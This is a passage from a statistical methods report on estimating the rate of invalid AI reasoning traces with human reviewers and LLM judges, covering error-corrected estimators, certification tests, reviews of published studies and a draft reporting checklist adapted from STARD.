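The top row gives 0.80X + 300 − 0.03X = 600, so X = 300 / 0.77, or about 390. The corrected invalid rate is 3.9%, and nearly half of the judge's flags are false alarms. With letters in place of the numbers, this is the Rogan–Gladen estimator again:

p = (flag rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The numerator subtracts the flags the judge would raise if every trace were valid. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that flags valid and invalid traces equally often, and 0.77 here.

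When invalid traces are rare, a small change in specificity can change the answer completely.

| Specificity | Flags expected if every trace were valid | Corrected invalid rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 6.3% |
| 97% | 300 | 3.9% |
| 95% | 500 | 1.3% |
| 94% | 600 | 0% |
| 93% | 700 | −1.4% |

At a specificity of 94%, the judge would raise all 600 flags even if the model never made a mistake. At any lower specificity, the formula gives a negative rate, which analysts usually report as zero. A negative result can come from chance, but it can also mean that the judge's measured error rates don't apply to these traces. Sensitivity matters much less in this example. Lowering it from 80% to 70% raises the corrected rate only from 3.9% to 4.5%.

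### Why human labels still limit the result

The developer has to estimate specificity from valid traces in the calibration set. If the judge wrongly flags six of 200 valid traces, its estimated specificity is 97%, with a standard error of √(0.97 × 0.03 / 200), or 1.2 percentage points, and an exact 95% interval of 93.6% to 98.9%. The corrected invalid rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 6.2%, even if the developer knew the sensitivity exactly.

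Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that combines all the sources of error. (They treat a correct answer as the positive, so their sensitivity is specificity here.) If f is the flag rate, n the number of traces the judge reads, and m the number of calibration traces of each kind, the squared standard error of the corrected rate is

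[f(1 − f)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m_invalid + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m_valid] / J².

With 10,000 judged traces and a calibration set of 200 valid and 200 invalid traces, the standard error is 1.54 points. Judging a million traces reduces it only to 1.51, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 valid calibration traces. This estimate is less precise than one from people reading 400 random traces without a judge, which would have a standard error of 0.97 points. The calibration set also takes more human reading, since people would have to read about 5,100 random traces to find 200 invalid ones.

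Dividing the labels better between valid and invalid traces helps. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten traces of each kind to get rough error rates. The developer then collects the rest in roughly this ratio:

invalid / valid = (flagged / passed) × √(miss rate / false alarm rate).

In the example, the ratio is 0.064 × 2.58, or 0.165, so 400 labels would be split between 57 invalid traces and 343 valid ones. This split reduces the standard error from 1.54 to 1.22 points. Many developers would instead fill the calibration set with invalid traces, which is the right choice for measuring sensitivity but not for correcting a count when invalid traces are rare.

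Lee and colleagues recommend an interval that builds on this formula and adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes it more reliable in small samples. They simulated a judge that misses 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration labels. Over 10,000 runs at each of 21 true rates, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw count almost never did, except at a few rates where its two kinds of error canceled out.

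A confidence interval that correctly accounts for the judge's errors can still be wider than one from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected count is more precise than an estimate that uses the same number of human labels on a random sample, assuming that the judge can read unlimited traces. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction never helps when both are below about 85%. At 90%, it helps only if between 17% and 83% of traces are invalid. At 99%, it helps if the invalid rate is above about 1%. Safety claims usually concern low invalid rates, where the judge has to be extremely accurate to help.

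They also placed seven current models on this scale, using people's preferences between chatbot answers as the ground truth. None was accurate enough for the correction to save labour, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Whether a judge saves labour therefore depends on the task as well as the judge.

### Starting from the human sample instead

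Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses the same data differently. It starts from the invalid rate that people find in a random sample, then uses the judge to check whether the sample was typical:

estimate = rate found by people + λ × (flag rate in the unread traces − flag rate in the sample).

Suppose people read 400 random traces and find 19 invalid, or 4.75%. The judge flags 30 of those 400 traces (7.5%) but only 6% of the traces nobody read. The sample seems to contain more suspicious traces than usual, so 4.75% is probably too high. The original method sets λ to 1, which subtracts the full 1.5-point difference and gives 3.25%. That adjusts too much, because only about half of this judge's flags are right. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, here about 0.5, and gives 4.0%. If the judge were useless, λ would be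 close to zero and the estimate would stay close to the human figure of 4.75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator lacks this protection because it divides by J, which is close to zero for a bad judge.

The table compares the methods for the judge in the example, which reads 10,000 traces, with 400 human labels in every row.

| Method | Traces people label | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 400 at random | 0.97 |
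| Rogan–Gladen | 200 valid, 200 invalid | 1.54 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 343 valid, 57 invalid | 1.22 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 400 at random | 0.98 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 400 at random | 0.76 |

Only the last method improves on human reading alone. The share of human labels it can save is roughly the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies this rule to machine translation. In the example the squared correlation is 0.39, so about 240 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts could give an estimate as precise as 400 human labels alone.

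Gao and colleagues also compared translation systems using only a language model's scores. The 95% intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding a small human sample brought that figure close to 95%. However, the usual significance test for the combined method can be too lenient when there are few human labels, partly because it estimates λ and the standard error from the same small sample. If people find no invalid traces, the standard error is zero, as it is without a judge, so the developer still needs the exact bound from the human sample.

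Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, with a random calibration set and large samples, even the untuned prediction-powered estimate is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. Under those conditions, no method is more precise than the tuned version for yes-or-no verdicts. In simulations of 2,000 items, with judges that were right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned prediction-powered intervals.

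Another experiment used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, with human labels for a tenth of the data.

| Method | Average width of a 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 0.27 to 0.30 |

A win rate can only lie between 0 and 1, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals rule out very little. The best intervals are not impressive either. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 human labels, which alone would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide by the ordinary formula. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, which corresponds to saving roughly 2% to 22% of the labels.

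The large advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the calibration set doesn't have to contain the natural share of invalid traces. Suppose the true rate is 3.9% and the developer builds a calibration set that is half invalid. People find a rate of 50% in that set and the judge flags 41.5%. The prediction-powered estimate with λ = 1 adds the difference of 8.5 points to the judge's 6% flag rate on the unlabelled traces, which gives 14.5%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 3.9%, because it takes only the judge's two error rates from the calibration set. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by simulation, varying the share of correct answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75% while keeping it at 50% in the test set. Only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. A developer should therefore use the tuned prediction-powered estimate with a random sample and Rogan–Gladen with an enriched one. Neither method corrects for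 a calibration set whose errors are easier to spot than the model's own.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third estimator for developers with very few labels. The estimator fits the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower with items grouped by the judge's confidence. If the plausible range is wrong, the estimates will be somewhat biased. That may be acceptable for tracking progress during development, but it is harder to defend in a certificate.

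### Reusing a calibration set for another model

A judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on the traces it reads as well as on the judge itself. Measuring them once and reusing the same Rogan–Gladen correction for every new model would save many human labels, but it can give the wrong invalid rate. Suppose a new model has the same invalid rate as the old one, 3.9%, but its errors are subtler and the judge catches 40% of them instead of 80%. The judge now flags 4.4% of traces, from which the old correction estimates an invalid rate of 1.9%. The new model would seem about twice as good as the old one, even though their invalid rates are the same.

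*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a real case in which using one calibration set for two models reversed their ranking. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With the shared calibration set, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points with Mistral Large as the judge (95% interval 19 to 49) and by 22 points with Gemma 4 as the judge (12 to 34).

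Both judges were far worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18 compared with 0.38 and 0.53. The correction divides by J, so it magnifies any mismatch between the calibration set and the model, especially when the judge is weak. Separate calibration sets removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval with Mistral Large then ran from −64 to +53 points. Tuned prediction-powered estimates of 13 to 15 points were in the right direction, but most of their intervals lay entirely above the true difference.

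The paper recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals, before anyone reuses a calibration set. This check can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 significantly behind, by 6 to 9 points.

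Checking also takes much of the labour that reusing old labels was meant to save. In the running example, a fall in specificity from 97% to 95% changes the corrected rate from 3.9% to 1.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, a developer would need to label about 670 valid traces from the new model, and would then have little reason to reuse the old labels.

### Testing a limit with a noisy judge

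A certificate usually requires deciding whether the invalid rate is below some limit, rather than estimating the rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. The developer supplies the limit, an acceptable chance of certifying a bad model (say 5%), a small set of outputs with both human and judge verdicts, and a large set with only judge verdicts.

1. Estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the small set.
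2. Convert the limit into a flag rate, by working out how many traces the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit.
3. Lower that flag rate by a safety margin that covers the uncertainty in both sets, and certify the model only if the judge flags fewer traces than this.

If the limit is 5%, the judge from the example would flag 0.03 + 0.77 × 0.05 = 6.85% of traces from a model exactly at the limit. With 200 calibration traces of each kind, the margin of 1.645 standard errors is 1.9 points, so the model passes only if the judge flags less than 4.9%. The judge flagged 6%, so the model fails, even though its corrected rate of 3.9% is below the limit.

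Feng and colleagues' theorem limits the chance of error to 5% plus a term that disappears only as both sets grow, which is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee they describe. They acknowledge that the bell-curve approximation behind the test may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest exact intervals as a future improvement. The error rate stayed at about 5% in their experiments, but these used limits such as 25% and tasks such as detecting toxic comments. They also warn against choosing a judge on the same labels that calibrate it, since trying several judges and keeping the one with the most favorable result raises the chance of certifying a bad model.

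The test's low power is a bigger problem when the limit is low. With a limit of 5%, a model whose true invalid rate is 1% would pass about 83% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% if people read 400 random traces instead. With a limit of 1%, even a perfect model would pass the judge-based test only about 16% of the time, because 200 valid calibration traces are too few to establish that the judge's flags are all false alarms. Raising that to 50% would take about 1,600 valid calibration traces, whereas people could certify the same model without a judge by reading 299 traces.

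Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which their test beats human reading with the same labels. For a model close to the limit, this condition matches the one Lee and colleagues found for estimates. Tests based on prediction-powered inference were usually more powerful, but Feng and colleagues accept this loss because developers can learn from their test how good the judge is and how much they would gain from a better one. All the practical methods fell well short of an ideal test that used the judge's exact error rates.

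When errors are rare, a judge is more useful if people read every trace it flags and dismiss the false alarms, because then only its sensitivity affects the estimate of the invalid rate. Suppose the judge flags 300 of 10,000 traces and people find all 300 valid. If the judge caught 160 of 200 known invalid traces in a detection study, its sensitivity is at least 74%, and the upper bound on the invalid rate is about 0.05%. Reading 300 random traces and finding them all valid would give a bound of 1%. But the 0.05% bound holds only if people found the 200 known invalid traces without the judge's help and those traces were as hard to spot as the model's own errors.

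### When a judge can save at most half the labels

How much human labelling could an ideal correction save? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the answer is at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. It doesn't matter how many traces the judge reads. The theorem has four conditions:

- People and the judge both give yes-or-no verdicts.
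- People label a random sample, without choosing which items to read.
- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average whatever the true rate is.
- The judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are.

The proof first shows that no unbiased estimate can beat tuned prediction-powered inference. How much human reading this method saves depends on the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the truth, and the proof then shows that this squared correlation can't exceed one half under the last condition.

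Suppose 100 of 10,000 traces are invalid and a judge makes 100 mistakes. The most useful judge with that many mistakes catches all 100 invalid traces and wrongly flags 100 valid ones. Half of its flags are wrong, and the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.49. A judge that never flags anything also makes 100 mistakes, but its verdicts contain no information, so it saves no reading. Both judges agree with the truth 99% of the time, so a developer can learn very little from a high agreement rate about how much reading a judge will save.

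In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible saving in human labels was usually well below half. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded half only when a leading model judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict increased the saving a little. They also extended the theorem to judges that are somewhat better than the model being judged. For example, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of four.

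The last condition is the easiest to dispute for reasoning traces, because checking an argument can be much easier than finding one. Dorner and colleagues say that larger savings are possible when evaluation is substantially easier than the task, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised evaluator. A proof checker such as Lean is an extreme case, since it can verify a formal proof that it could never have found. For reasoning in ordinary English, the condition is more likely to hold as models improve. If only 1% of a model's traces are invalid, the judge has to be right on more than 99% of them before the savings can exceed the limit.

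Developers can also sample some traces for human reading more heavily than others. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered evaluation assumes a fixed sampling scheme, but that newer methods use the results so far to choose which labels to collect next. Even a simple uneven sample can beat the limit. In the running example, people could read 104 of the 600 flagged traces and 296 of the 9,400 others, and the developer could weight each group by its size. The standard error would be 0.59 points, compared with 0.97 for 400 random traces, so each label would be as informative as about 2.7 labels from a random sample. However, the estimate would depend on the two or three invalid traces that people could expect to find among the 296, so the developer would need exact intervals.

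Adding more judges helps less than it might seem to, because different models tend to notice the same things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms that people and three AI systems had made of 82 published papers. Pairs of AI reviewers shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of people. Some of that overlap may be real flaws that any careful reader should find, and the study looked at criticisms of papers rather than verdicts on reasoning traces. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points matched nothing that a person had raised, so a judge may add more to a human review than to another judge's.

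## What published trace reviews report, and what a checklist should require

Six recent works contain eight human reviews of traces or parts of traces, and few of these reviews follow the designs described in earlier sections. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, asked annotators whether each step followed from the supplied documents and whether the steps together led to the answer. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists look for errors in solutions to difficult questions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, studied traces in which a model used a tool, such as a program or an encyclopedia search, and then gave a wrong answer. One of their reviews examined how the model had misused the tool's output, and the other checked labels that GPT-5 had assigned.

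In the other three works, people labelled the form of the reasoning. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, had people name the kind of reasoning in short passages, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), raters marked whether answers contained any reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), people labelled whether models had graded flawed homework by solving the problem themselves or by following the student's steps.

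These eight reviews are a selection, not a survey, so they can't show how common any practice is. "Not stated" means that the passage giving the counts does not mention the point.

| Review | What people read | How the researchers chose it | Reviewers | Hidden from reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 2,598 traces | Random questions, then screening; three models per question | Six, two per trace, plus an adjudicator | Model names; answers until the later stages |
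| Yeadon and colleagues, main study | 174 traces | Hard physics questions; three models per question | Physicists, nearly always one per trace | Source of each label, at adjudication |
| Yeadon and colleagues, pilot | 18 traces | Six questions from the same collection | Six, each reading every trace | Each other's verdicts |
| Zhao and colleagues, misuse of tools | 240 traces with wrong answers | 80 per model, stratified by an automatic guess at the cause | Three experts, each reading every trace | Each other's verdicts, but not the correct answer |
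| Zhao and colleagues, check of GPT-5 | 100 traces with wrong answers | Not stated | Number not stated | Not stated |
| Jeong and colleagues | 84 passages | Sample from traces with correct answers | Seven, including three authors; three per passage | Each other's labels |
| *Spontaneous reasoning* | 150 answers | Weighted sample | Two | The judge's labels and each other's |
| *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* | 100 traces | Not stated | The authors | Not stated |

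The intervals in the next table are new arithmetic on the published figures. They use the Wilson method and treat every item as independent.

| Review | Agreement between people | Reason for the number | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | At least 95% on each yes-or-no label | Balance between three question sets | 684 of 2,598 traces failed (26%) | 25% to 28% |
| Yeadon and colleagues, main study | Almost no second readings | Limited resources | Physicists and AI models agreed on whether an error existed in 79% of 174 | 73% to 85% |
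| Yeadon and colleagues, pilot | 86% on whether an error existed | Not stated | All agreed on whether the final answer was right in 15 of 18 | 61% to 94% |
| Zhao and colleagues, misuse of tools | Kappa 0.49 | Equal numbers per model | Model absorbed contradictory evidence in 83 of 240 (35%) | 29% to 41% |
| Zhao and colleagues, check of GPT-5 | Kappa 0.83 | Not stated | GPT-5 matched the human majority on 72 of 100 | 63% to 80% |
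| Jeong and colleagues | Kappa 0.67 | Not stated | GPT-5 matched the human majority on 64 of 84 (76%) | 66% to 84% |
| *Spontaneous reasoning* | 82% | Not stated | The judge matched the first rater on 84% of 150 | 77% to 89%, ignoring the weights |
| *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* | Not stated | Not stated | The judge matched the human label on 73 of 100 | 64% to 81% |

Only Chu et al. and Yeadon et al. asked people whether the reasoning was valid. GPT-5's scores of 72% and 76% measure how well it sorts text into categories, and it could be better or worse at recognising an invalid step.

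No paper cites a target precision as the reason for its sample size. This matters most when a small human-reviewed sample is used to validate a model that labels thousands of traces. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5 to label 5,725 traces that had wrong answers and found that in 36.6% of them the evidence seemed to support the answer. Sampling error alone would give that figure a margin of about 1.2 percentage points. But GPT-5 disagreed with people on 28 of the 100 traces they checked, so the true share could differ from 36.6% by much more. Measuring an agreement rate of 72% to within five percentage points would have required about 310 traces.

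The way researchers choose traces can also make an interval misleading. In the review of tool misuse, a program first assigned each failure a likely cause, and the researchers used these labels to choose a sample that covered every cause. The 35% in the table therefore doesn't estimate how often models absorb contradictory evidence, and the interval from 29% to 41% would apply only to a random sample. The 35% is also an average across three models, whose rates were 16%, 33% and 55%.

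Yeadon and colleagues had physicists annotate 198 traces, including some that the study later dropped. The physicists returned 204 annotations, so at most six traces had a second expert reader. The lead author settled 42 of the 237 final labels, including 16 of the 24 for traces that reached a correct answer through an error. The study's most important labels therefore depend heavily on one person's judgment, although the lead author did not know which side had proposed each label.

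### Details that change the result

In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,376 traces into valid and invalid, mostly using language models. Three models judged each trace three times. If one label received more than 80% of the nine verdicts, weighted by the models' stated confidence, that label stood. Two people settled the rest. A trace with an error that all three models confidently overlooked would therefore have been labelled valid without human review.

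Yin and colleagues counted a trace as valid only if it was consistent and progressed coherently towards a solution, and they listed unnecessary detours among the possible flaws. They found that invalid traces were much longer than valid ones. For one model, the averages were 6,609 and 3,690 tokens. The definition of "valid" may explain part of this difference, because detours make a trace longer and also more likely to count as invalid.

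In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), models suggested the critical mistake in each AI agent's run, and people then chose the final label. The paper tested whether the suggestions had swayed people by measuring how often each model's suggestion matched the final label. But a high match rate could mean either that people deferred to the models or that the suggestions were good.

Projects also differ in how many traces get a second reader. Two annotators labelled every coding trace for *TrajAudit* (2026), and a third person settled their disagreements. For *CodeTracer* (2026), two annotators labelled a random 15% of runs, with a kappa of 0.73. Double-labelling a random subset is enough to measure agreement, but it leaves one annotator's mistakes in the other 85% uncorrected.

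Reviewers sometimes can't reach a verdict. The four annotators for *ARBOR* (2026), a tool that locates reasoning failures, could answer "undecided", and did so on 11 cards about abandoned approaches, roughly an eighth of such cards. If there were 88 of these cards and the annotators confirmed the tool's verdict on 60 of the 77 they could decide, its precision would be 78% excluding the undecided cards. Including them, it would be between 68% and 81%, depending on how many of the tool's verdicts on those cards were correct.

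### STARD and QUADAS

STARD 2015, the checklist that supplied the vocabulary for this subject, exists because reports of medical tests often left out such details. Bossuyt and colleagues explain that a group of researchers and journal editors published the first version in 2003, and a steering committee began revising it ten years later. The group, by then 85 people, proposed and endorsed changes in a two-round web survey. The committee discussed the draft at a two-day meeting in Amsterdam in 2014, then tested it with researchers and peer reviewers.

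The result is a one-page list of 30 items, which the group regards as a minimum. The items that matter most for traces ask investigators to report:

- who was eligible, and whether the sample was random, consecutive or one of convenience (items 6 to 9)
- how they applied the reference standard and why they chose it (items 10 and 11)
- what the readers of each test knew about the other test's result (item 13)
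- the intended sample size and how they determined it (item 18)
- a diagram showing how many people entered and left the study at each stage (item 19)
- the full table of test results against the reference standard, and estimates with intervals (items 23 and 24).

The items on sample size, study registration and access to the protocol were new in 2015. The last two make selective reporting harder.

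STARD-AI, published in 2025, adds or modifies 18 items for studies in which the test under evaluation uses AI. The additions include items on the data behind the system and its fairness to different groups. The checklist suits studies that measure an automated judge's accuracy better than studies of human reviewers.

STARD covers only whether a report describes what the investigators did. A study with a convenience sample satisfies item 9 if the investigators report that they used one. People reviewing other researchers' studies use a tool called QUADAS to judge whether the choice was a good one. The original 2003 version has 14 questions, each answered yes, no or unclear. QUADAS-2, from 2011, groups the questions into four areas: the choice of patients, the test, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of the study. The assessor judges the risk of bias in each.

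One of the original questions concerns incorporation bias, which arises when the test under evaluation forms part of the reference standard. To avoid this, Yeadon and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 as judges, because both models had helped to produce the reference labels. They did test Fable 5, which they had accidentally consulted on about three disputed traces, but they report that leaving Fable 5 out does not change their main conclusion.

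### Whether checklists change practice

The medical evidence suggests that checklists improve reporting a little. Bossuyt and colleagues write that studies published after the first STARD list reported 1.4 more items on average than earlier ones (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2).

Fontela, Pant Pai and colleagues (2009), in *Quality and Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in TB, HIV and Malaria*, examined 90 studies from 2004 to 2006, soon after the STARD checklist appeared. None of the studies mentioned STARD, and only 10 of the 46 journals that published them required it. 16% of the studies reported whether the people reading the tests were blinded. The review didn't include earlier studies for comparison, so it can't show whether the checklist helped, but it does show that publishing a checklist doesn't ensure that researchers use it.

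A later study, *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to testing STARD's effect. In 2017, the journal *European Radiology* began encouraging authors to follow STARD. The researchers scored 42 of the journal's studies from 2015 and 72 from 2019 on 29 of the STARD items. The average rose from 15.1 to 16.3, and the published standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 2.1 items for the gain. Reporting may have been improving in other journals too, and the two scorers knew when each study had appeared.

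| Item | Reported in 2015 | Reported in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | 21% | 50% |
| Table of results against the reference standard | 10% | 19% |
| Blinding of those applying the reference standard | 21% | 26% |
| Intended sample size | 7% | 4% |
| Handling of unclear results | 17% | 6% |

Authors can draw a flow diagram after a study ends, but they can't honestly report an intended sample size unless they chose one beforehand, which may be why reporting of that item did not improve. The counts behind the last two rows are small, so the declines could be due to chance.

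Studies can score well overall and still have the same gap. Gomez-Buendia and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of animal tuberculosis, which met 81% of the applicable requirements in a version of STARD for latent class models. But only three of the studies explained their sample size, and only three included a flow diagram.

### A draft checklist for trace reviews

The following checklist adapts STARD 2015 for human reviews of traces. It is new, and no standards body has endorsed it. The right-hand column lists the STARD items each entry is based on.

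| | What to report | STARD items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The claim that the review should support: which model version, which tasks, which property and what limit | 3, 4 |
| 2 | What makes a trace invalid, including the rule for abandoned approaches and harmless slips | 12 |
| 3 | Which traces were eligible, and why any were excluded | 6, 8 |
| 4 | How the traces were sampled, and how many came from each question | 7, 9 |
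| 5 | The reviewers' number, expertise, training and ties to the developer | 10a |
| 6 | How the true status of each trace was settled, including any part played by a model | 10b, 11 |
| 7 | What reviewers and reference experts could see at each stage | 13 |
| 8 | How many verdicts were undecided or missing, and what happened to them | 15, 16 |
| 9 | The planned numbers of traces, known invalid traces and reviewers, with the calculation and the stopping rule | 18 |
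| 10 | A flow diagram from all traces generated to those analysed | 19 |
| 11 | The kinds of error among invalid traces, and how many valid traces looked suspicious | 21 |
| 12 | The full table of verdicts against the reference standard, using verdicts from before any discussion | 23 |
| 13 | Estimates with 95% intervals that allow for related traces | 14, 24 |
| 14 | The protocol, the number of reviews begun, and who paid | 28, 29, 30 |

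Earlier sections give the reasons for these items:

- "Reasoning traces, validity and the vocabulary of diagnostic tests" covers items 1 and 2.
- "Which traces are reviewed: spectrum bias and verification bias" covers items 3, 4, 8, 10 and 11.
- "How many invalid traces and reviewers are needed to measure detection" covers item 5 and part of item 9.
- "Deciding what the correct verdict is" covers items 6 and 12.
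- "What human reviewers can detect and what should be hidden from them" covers item 7.
- "How many traces must be read to bound the rate of invalid ones" covers items 13 and 14 and the rest of item 9.

Yeadon and colleagues' experiment with automated judges shows how much item 7 can matter. Eight judges read the same physics solutions with and without the correct answer. On average, they flagged 62% of invalid traces without the answer and 84% with it. Almost all the improvement came from traces with wrong answers. For invalid traces that reached the right answer, detection changed by −8 points, with an interval from −20 to +3.

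The researchers then gave seven of the judges a false answer key. For each of 82 traces with wrong answers, they presented the trace's own answer as the certified one. The share of these traces that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. Answer keys can also be wrong by accident, and 16 of the 99 questions the researchers examined closely had a faulty reference answer. People might react less strongly than these models, but a sensitivity figure for either is hard to interpret without knowing what the judge or reviewer could see.

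### The checklist applied to one study

Chu and colleagues describe their review unusually well, so it is a useful test of the checklist. Some gaps are not their fault, because they did not set out to certify a model.

| Item | What the study reports |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim | How often three named models give traces whose steps are sound but which don't answer the question or support the answer. No limit to certify |
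| 2. Definition | Every step of substance must have support, and the trace must pursue the question and establish the answer |
| 3. Eligibility | 866 of 1,300 questions, with counted reasons for the 434 exclusions |
| 4. Sampling | Random, from three sets of questions; three traces per question |
| 5. Reviewers | Six annotators and an adjudicator, each annotator seeing at most one trace per question |
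| 6. Reference standard | Two independent readings; the adjudicator settled disagreements and inconsistent labels |
| 7. Blinding | Model names hidden; the model's answer shown only after the steps were judged, and the correct answer last |
| 8. Missing data | Nine of 3,900 outputs had no answer; those questions were dropped for all three models |
| 9. Planned size | Set to balance the question sets, not to reach a target precision |
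| 10. Flow | Counts at every stage |
| 11. Kinds of error | 539 traces with an unsupported step; 145 that failed only as a whole |
| 12. Verdicts | Agreement before adjudication, and how the final labels combine |
| 13. Intervals | Given for the main shares, but treating traces on the same question as independent |
| 14. Protocol | Guidelines frozen before labelling, and a fixed random seed |

Some of these entries matter much more than others. The missing calculation in item 9 does little harm because the study is large. The interval for the 26% failure rate is 25% to 28% if all traces are independent, and widens only to 23% to 29% if the three traces on each question always succeed or fail together. The same omission is more serious in a review of 84 passages.

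Item 3 limits what the result applies to. Screening removed questions with ambiguous wording or inadequate evidence, which left 278 of 300 questions from one set but only 255 of 600 from another. The researchers rightly say that their rates describe the questions that passed screening. A developer whose users ask ambiguous questions could not assume the same rates.

Item 6 shows a weakness that high agreement could hide. The adjudicator examined 823 traces, or 32%. The two annotators agreed on the other 1,775 and nobody checked those again, so any error they both missed would have remained.

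Item 11 matters for automated checks. The researchers tried three programs that compare claims with evidence, each set to flag at most 5% of reliable traces. The best caught 41% of the traces with an unsupported step but only 11% of those that failed as a whole. One trace that failed as a whole correctly works out that the director of *Moonstruck* was born first, then gives *Please Give* as the answer. Pooling the two kinds would give a sensitivity of about 34%, which is too low for the first kind and too high for the second.

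### Existing checklists

Several existing guides overlap with this one. Kevin Wei and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines in 2025. It deals with studies that compare people's performance on a task with a model's, so it covers recruiting and instructing people in detail. In a trace review, people judge the model's reasoning, so readers also need to know how often the reviewers miss errors. STREAM, a reporting standard from the same year, is for chemical and biological evaluations in developers' model reports. It covers how developers built and ran a test, but it was not designed for reviews of reasoning.

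*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes QUEST, a framework for human evaluation of medical language models that gives advice on recruiting evaluators and analysing their scores. The paper also proposes its own framework, MedJUDGE, for deciding whether an automated judge is safe to deploy. MedJUDGE covers validity, safety and accountability at three levels of clinical risk.

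Their review also shows why such guidance is needed. Of 49 healthcare studies that used automated judges, 13 had no human evaluators, and the other 36 had a median of three. Across all 49 studies, 36 did not test for bias. The review also warns that agreement figures can't reveal gaps in knowledge that a judge shares with the model it assesses. Items 6 and 11 of the draft, on who settled the labels and which kinds of error were reviewed, address part of this problem.

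The draft checklist does not replace the levels of evidence that Nwadike and colleagues propose, which classify what a developer has measured. It requires enough detail to judge how well the developer made those measurements. It would also need a survey and piloting like STARD's before anyone could call it a standard. The STARD group welcomes extensions but asks people to contact it before developing one.

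### Form and substance

A developer could complete all 14 items and still have run a poor review. If someone added the items up into a score, the easiest ones would also earn the most credit. All 114 radiology studies disclosed their funding and only six explained their sample size, but each item was worth one point. A well-run study can also score badly if it is poorly reported. Fontela and colleagues judged the reference standard adequate in 96% of the studies they reviewed, but only 10% of the studies properly described how they had carried it out.

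A checklist should ask for numbers instead of ticks, and it should not be totalled. Suppose two developers each read 299 traces, find no errors and tick a box for having measured their reviewers' sensitivity. The first developer's reviewers caught 125 of 139 invalid traces in that test, and the second's caught seven of ten. Both checklists would show the same tick, but a reader with the counts could calculate an upper bound on the rate of invalid traces of about 1.5% for the first model and 3.5% for the second.

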